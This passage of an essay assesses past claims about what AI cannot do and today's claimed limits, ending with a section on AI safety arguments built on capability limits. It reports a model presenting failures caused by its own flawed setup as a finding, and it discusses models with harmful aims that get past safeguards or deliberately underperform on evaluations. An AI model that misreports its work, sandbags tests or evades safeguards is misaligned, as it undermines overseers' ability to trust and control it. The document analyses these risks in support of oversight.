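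Other forecasters have recently made the opposite mistake. In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found that most people had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months.

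Todd himself predicted faster progress than most, but still underestimated it. He expected models to score 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 53 percent a year earlier. He says he had allowed for progress to return to its old pace after speeding up in 2024, and had also thought about scores in the wrong way. On the kind of curve the scores were following, going from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20, so a model that doubles a tiny score may soon have a high one.

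People who expected rapid progress made better forecasts, at least of test scores. Epoch AI reports a survey of 421 people, half of whom thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. But they underestimated the annualized revenue of three leading AI companies, expecting $16 billion when it was $30.4 billion.

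Brooks was mostly predicting when machines would work reliably in streets and homes, while Todd was mostly predicting what models could do on a computer, so the two do not really contradict each other. An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, found that forecasters in a prediction tournament underestimated progress on AI tests and overestimated other measures, such as computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic effects. Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or the overall economy, as most forecasters expected.

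Critics of AI have also been right much more often when they predicted "not yet" than when they predicted "never" or "no further". In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. His first prediction for 2026 is that nobody will build AI with general human abilities in 2026 or 2027. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, davegoldblatt had Claude and ChatGPT score 2,218 of Marcus's claims up to March 2026, and they gave the best scores to his claims about specific technical faults. These scores are weak evidence because no person checked them all.

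Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* examines a different kind of claim. Zitron, a critic of AI, repeatedly predicted that it would stop improving, and it kept improving. Luu has been just as critical of an optimist, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, finding that 7 percent of his predictions came true, compared with the 86 percent his supporters claim.

Some bold forecasts come true. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario, wrote a story about the next five years. He correctly predicted that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them work longer before answering. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he admits that he expected too much AI propaganda and was too hopeful about new chip factories. However, journalists are much more likely to revisit an old forecast that turned out well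 than a forgotten one.

### Estimates by kind of claim

A single base rate would mix all these cases together. The following estimates are rough judgments for someone who knows only what kind of claim it is:

| Claim | Chance that it fails | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| AI can never do some task, from observation or design | 65% eventually | 30–90% |
| The same, for a task done on a computer | 40% within five years | 20–75% |
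| The same, for a task that needs a body | 15% within five years | 5–35% |
| A type of machine cannot do something, from a checked theorem | Under 1% | Close to zero |
| Only humans, among animals, have some ability | 50% eventually, counting claims that shrink | 20–80% |

The first estimate is close to the table's figure of 63 percent, which assumes that failures are three times as likely to be recorded. Its range is wide because it rests on only 12 claims. Even if those claims were a random sample, a standard calculation that treats every rate as equally likely at the start would put the rate between 59 and 93 percent. If failures are three times as likely to be recorded, the lower figure falls to about 32 percent.

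The estimate for theorems applies only to exactly what someone has proved. Engineers got around the limits on perceptrons and transformers without refuting either theorem. A critic who infers a limit on AI in general from a theorem about one kind of machine is arguing from design, so the much higher first estimate applies. Lucas's argument needs similar treatment because the conclusion he drew from Gödel's theorem is not certain, even though the theorem is.

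The record supports no useful base rate for claims that rest on a definition. If "meaning" requires something that no answer could reveal, better answers will never refute the claim that machines lack it. People may still decide to change their definition, but a failure rate would then measure how people use the word, not what machines can do.

For animals, 6 of 10 claims failed, and the same correction for memory would reduce this to 33 percent. An estimate of 50 percent lies between the two. The estimate should probably be higher for claims about a single narrow skill and lower for claims about language, since nobody has yet found an animal that can converse.

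The five-year estimates are the least certain. The figure for computer tasks is twice the historical rate of 20 percent because models have recently improved faster than most forecasters expected. The figure for physical tasks is lower because robots have repeatedly arrived later than promised, and even Brooks, whom others called a pessimist, was too hopeful about them. Both figures could soon be out of date, as the forecasts about mathematics were.

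## Limits claimed for AI in late 2026

Researchers test AI models so often that people can usually judge today's claims on much more than a base rate. In late 2026 critics often say that AI lacks research judgment, does not learn from experience on the job, and cannot match human physical skill, and that language models are a dead end. Some also cite theorems that seem to make errors unavoidable. A few of these claims began as "not yet" and became "cannot" as people repeated them.

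### Research judgment

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave AI agents some tasks from his job. The agents failed all of them, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. His colleagues then built a larger test, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each tried 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

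The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the standards that Epoch sets for its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean the models are 65 percent of the way to automating the work. The models may have met the easier standards, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work they produced if an employee had submitted it.

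One of their examples shows what "research judgment" means. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, whereas a good researcher would have suspected the setup first.

The Epoch researchers concluded that current models "cannot yet replace workers, at least not at Epoch". They based this on observation, and they expect models to become able to do the work one task at a time. They had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

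In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer ones, and again none met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of ordinary test scores. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which may be the most serious fault, because a model that cannot tell which version is better gains little from trying again. Still, if the two tests were about equally hard, the top score rose by 17 points in roughly a month.

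The search for unusual elliptic curves is a similar case from mathematics. These curves have equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and mathematicians look for points on them where x and y are both fractions. A curve's *rank* is, roughly, how many independent starting points are needed to generate all the others. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. The highest known rank was at least 28 in 2006 and at least 29 in 2024. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude needed only days to beat the old record.

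Searchers have since found three curves of rank at least 32. The University of Zagreb's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) gives the equation of one and 32 independent points on it. But all the new curves came from a technique the mathematician Noam Elkies devised in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*. One of the searchers estimates that he and others have tried about 10¹⁹ curves this way. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the three record curves, thinks settling this would take "some kind of genuine new idea".

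According to Quanta's headline, the search showed AI's current limits. The search is weak evidence of a limit specific to AI, because human mathematicians have not had the new idea either. The column also appeared the day before Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, to which Claude had contributed ideas of its own.

Enthusiasts can point to other successes. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had wanted. That is high praise, but an intern's judgment still needs checking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, links to original academic research that Fable 5.2 did at the request of Ethan Mollick, a business professor, and calls the research interesting and useful. People impressed by a model naturally pick its best work, whereas Epoch chose its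 tasks beforehand.

The closest past case is Dreyfus's argument that a program cannot tell which of the countless facts about a horse race matter. Research judgment is mostly a harder version of this skill of telling which facts matter. Language models now have the easier version, which is some reason to expect that they will acquire the harder one.

### Relativity from what was known in 1911

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a much harder test. He would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that if it can, "that would be AGI". Hassabis uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

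Hassabis stated this marker before any machine had met it, so he can't have invented it to deny a machine credit. The test also has a clear pass mark. Astronomers in 1911 already knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity accounts for the difference, so a system that produced the right equations could check them against Mercury's orbit.

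A failure would be hard to interpret because much less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so a system might fail for lack of data rather than insight. The testers would also have to keep out every later document and avoid giving hints in their questions. A success would rest partly on Einstein's own work, since the training text would include two of his relevant papers. The 1907 paper proposed that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and the 1911 paper gave a first estimate of how far the sun bends starlight, about half the correct value.

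Hassabis also seems to repeat Hofstadter's mistake about chess. Only a person with broad intelligence could have discovered general relativity, but a machine might do it by an unfamiliar method and still be unable to run an office. The test is a good measure of whether AI can match the greatest scientists, but a worse measure of general intelligence, because nearly everyone has general intelligence and yet could not pass the test.

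### Learning on the job

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he did not think AGI was close because "continual learning is a huge bottleneck". A new employee may be of little use at first but improves for months, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works. The model can write notes and read them later, but it retains only what it wrote down, and much of what people learn at work is hard to put into words.

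That November Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they need far more examples before they can handle something new. NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* reports a related argument by Julian Togelius and colleagues that AI struggles to play a game it has never seen.

Epoch AI tests this with Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorized it, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. A model plays repeatedly and takes notes, and the researchers check whether its scores rise. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that in July 2026 they did not, even over 30 games. In October, Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported that GPT-6 Astra had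 achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch then banned. Spotting the card was good play, but high scores alone do not show that a model improves with practice.

Models have become much better at learning within a single session. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, in which the player must work out the goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9 percent and quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that it used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. AI can therefore learn some games it has never seen, but it is less impressive in longer ones. In Slay the Spire 2, a strategy game released this year, GPT-6 Astra won 35 percent of its games at the hardest setting, while Mantell and Stewart put the best human players'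 win rate at about 95 percent.

The claim that models do not keep improving over months of work still stands. Some of Turing's critics made a similar claim, that machines could not learn from experience, which Arthur Samuel's checkers program refuted in 1959. Since a program can improve through its own play, the present claim can only be about how companies build and run language models. Companies could keep training a model on the work it does, but new training can damage old abilities, and they would have to keep repeating safety tests on a model that changed every week. These are serious engineering problems, but neither is a reason to think that models can't be made to keep improving.

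### Hands

In September 2025 Rodney Brooks published an essay called *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Several companies were training humanoid robots on videos of people using their hands. Brooks objected that video does not record touch. The palm side of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and someone with numb fingertips takes several times as long to pick up a match and light it. He argued that networks learned to recognize speech and images because engineers already had good ways to record sound and light, and that engineers have nothing comparable for touch.

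This argument is based on how the robots are designed, and the word "today's" limits it to one kind of robot. It fits the slow progress of robots meant to help elderly people, and nobody has yet built one with the all-round skill of human hands.

The broader claim that machines cannot match human physical skill is already false for some skills. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported that their self-flying drone won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots. In 2024 a table tennis robot from Google DeepMind won 13 of 29 matches against people, beating all the beginners and losing to all the advanced players. Neither result answers Brooks, because the drone has no fingers and the table tennis robot, whose bat is fixed to its arm, hardly needs them.

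The closest past case is Descartes's action test. No machine has passed it, but its long survival is weaker evidence than the last decade of robotics. Engineers could get around Brooks's argument without refuting it by giving robots good touch sensors and training them on the resulting data, much as researchers got around the theorem about perceptrons by adding hidden units.

### Language models as a dead end

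Yann LeCun was still saying in 2026 that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. In September 2025 Richard Sutton told Patel that "Large language models are about mimicking people". Sutton is a pioneer of *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does, and he wanted machines that act, see what happens and learn from it. In June 2025 Gary Marcus wrote that people are "kidding themselves" if they see language models as a "direct route" to the kind of AGI that could transform society for the good.

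LeCun thinks that text leaves out most of what there is to know about the physical world. Sutton thinks that imitation gives a system no goal of its own to learn from. Marcus thinks that neural networks need help from explicit symbols and rules. All three base their arguments on how AI systems are designed, but fixing one of these problems would not satisfy the other two critics.

Developers have moved toward all of them. Leading models now train on images and video as well as text. Through reinforcement learning, they learn which chains of thought lead to correct answers, and they write programs or Lean code when exact rules matter. The October proofs are strong evidence against Sutton's remark as a description of current models, because there was no solution to mimic. The results from Earthborne Rangers are evidence for his view that something is still missing.

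If such a system becomes generally intelligent, critics could fairly say that pure text prediction was not enough. This would not be moving the goalposts, because they said in advance what they thought was missing. But "dead end" would be a poor description, since developers would have succeeded by adding to language models, not abandoning them. Some people think this has already happened. Latent Space reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says AGI is here, and Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" because its abilities are uneven.

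Of two similar past predictions, Dreyfus was right that hand-written rules would lead nowhere, but Minsky and Papert were wrong to expect the same of neural networks with many layers. Language models look more like the neural networks of 1985 than like Cyc, a system of hand-written rules, because they have improved every few months while Cyc made little progress in decades.

### Errors that theorems make unavoidable

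In January 2024 Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli published a paper called *Hallucination Is Inevitable*. A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as true. The simplest version of their proof starts with a numbered list of all possible language models and another of all possible questions. They then define an answer key in which the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong.

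The proof is sound, but it uses an answer key designed only to make models fail, and it counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Adam Kalai and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI, studied a more realistic case in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out. They showed that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about a fifth of the birthdays wrong.

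They nevertheless denied that hallucinations are inevitable, because a finished model can decline to answer. They blamed the usual tests, which give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never costs anything. Suppose a wrong answer cost three points instead. A model with a probability p of being right would expect to score

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3,

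which is above zero only when p is more than 75 percent. Below that, it should say that it doesn't know.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* proves a result closer to Gödel's theorem. If a system never makes a false claim, and people assume that it never does, people can solve some problems that it cannot. This does not prevent a system from making fewer mistakes than people, who are not always accurate either.

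The closest past case is the theorem that limits what a transformer can compute in one pass. That theorem also still holds, but models get around the limit by writing out their reasoning. These proofs don't show that AI will always make too many errors to be relied on, and a critic who concludes that they do is arguing from how AI is designed.

### What would refute each claim

The chances below are rough judgments. Each starts from the base rate for that kind of claim and is adjusted for the evidence about the specific claim.

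| Claim | Kind | A result that would refute it | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI lacks research judgment | Not yet | A model meets Epoch's full employee standard on every research task | 85% |
| AI does not learn lastingly on the job | Not yet | After six months in a job, a model clearly outperforms a fresh copy that has the same documents | 65% |
| Today's humanoid robots won't learn dexterity | Cannot, for one design | A robot trained on video, without touch data, handles unfamiliar objects as well as an ordinary adult | 15% |
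| Language models are a dead end | Cannot | A system built around a language model can learn nearly any job done on a computer | 45% |
| Some errors are unavoidable | Cannot, by theorem | Someone finds a mistake in the proofs | Under 1% |

The first two chances are well above the usual 40 percent for tasks done on a computer because Epoch's scores are rising quickly and a company could make a lot of money selling a model that learned on the job. The third is the base rate for tasks that need a body. The fourth is lower than the first two because passing that test would require both of those abilities and many others.

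### Patel's forecast and Erdil's

Patel has changed his mind since calling continual learning a bottleneck. In a November 2026 essay, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence, AI far beyond any human, was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

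Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. He saw about a 20 percent chance that AI would speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. His timeline has probably shortened too. In 2025, he and Tamay Besiroglu argued to Patel that AGI was about three decades away, though Erdil may not mean quite the same thing by AGI and full automation.

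The 2030 and 2040 forecasts differ partly because they predict different things. Full automation includes plumbing and nursing, so it depends on robot hands, while an AI could match experts in many fields without them. The main disagreement is over how far AI's success in mathematics predicts its success in other work. A model can try thousands of ideas for a proof and keep the ones that succeed because a computer can check them, but no program can check whether an experiment was worth running. Epoch's results support Erdil's view, since models did best on well-defined tasks and worst on those that needed judgment, but the rise in the top score supports Patel's.

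Neither claims that AI cannot do these things. A median of 2040 also means an even chance that human work will be fully automated by then, and few people would consider 2040 far off.

### Safety arguments that rest on a limit

AI companies use what their models cannot do as evidence that the models are safe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) considered whether Anthropic's models might pursue aims that nobody intended and so contribute to a catastrophe, and called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for such risks from very low to low.

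METR, an organization that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI, reviewed that rating in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to give the models good aims. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

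Such an argument can fail suddenly. To cause a catastrophe deliberately, a model must have a harmful aim, be able to carry it out, and get past the safeguards. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of these are 10 percent, 1 percent and 50 percent, which multiply to a risk of 0.05 percent. If a new model has a 60 percent chance of being able to carry out the aim, the risk rises to 3 percent, sixty times as high, even though its aims and the safeguards are no worse. The true increase would probably be larger, because a more capable model is also better at getting past safeguards.

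The reviewers know that these arguments will not cover every future model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic extended its conclusion to future models only within a stated scope. According to a review by METR (2026), another Anthropic argument, about AI that automates research, covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. A model beyond the limit needs a new argument, which must rest on good aims or good safeguards, the parts that METR found least convincing.

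It is also hard to tell when a model has crossed the limit. Researchers have often missed abilities because their tests were badly designed, and a model with bad aims would have a reason to fail on purpose. Abilities can change quickly between tests. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from barely beating the original Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of games at its basic setting. METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

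The poor record of claims about what AI will never do is a reason to doubt that a dangerous ability will stay out of reach, but it does not show how soon AI will gain that ability. Evidence that an ability is near has to be specific to that ability, such as rising scores, partial successes and the amount of work going into it.

People planning for safety can act without knowing when models will overcome a limit, because one possible mistake is much worse than the other. They will build some safeguards too early if they treat a lasting limit as temporary, but they may have no safeguards when the models improve if they treat a temporary limit as lasting. A 15 percent chance that models will overcome a limit within five years may be too small to interest an investor, but it is far too large for a safety argument that depends on the limit lasting.
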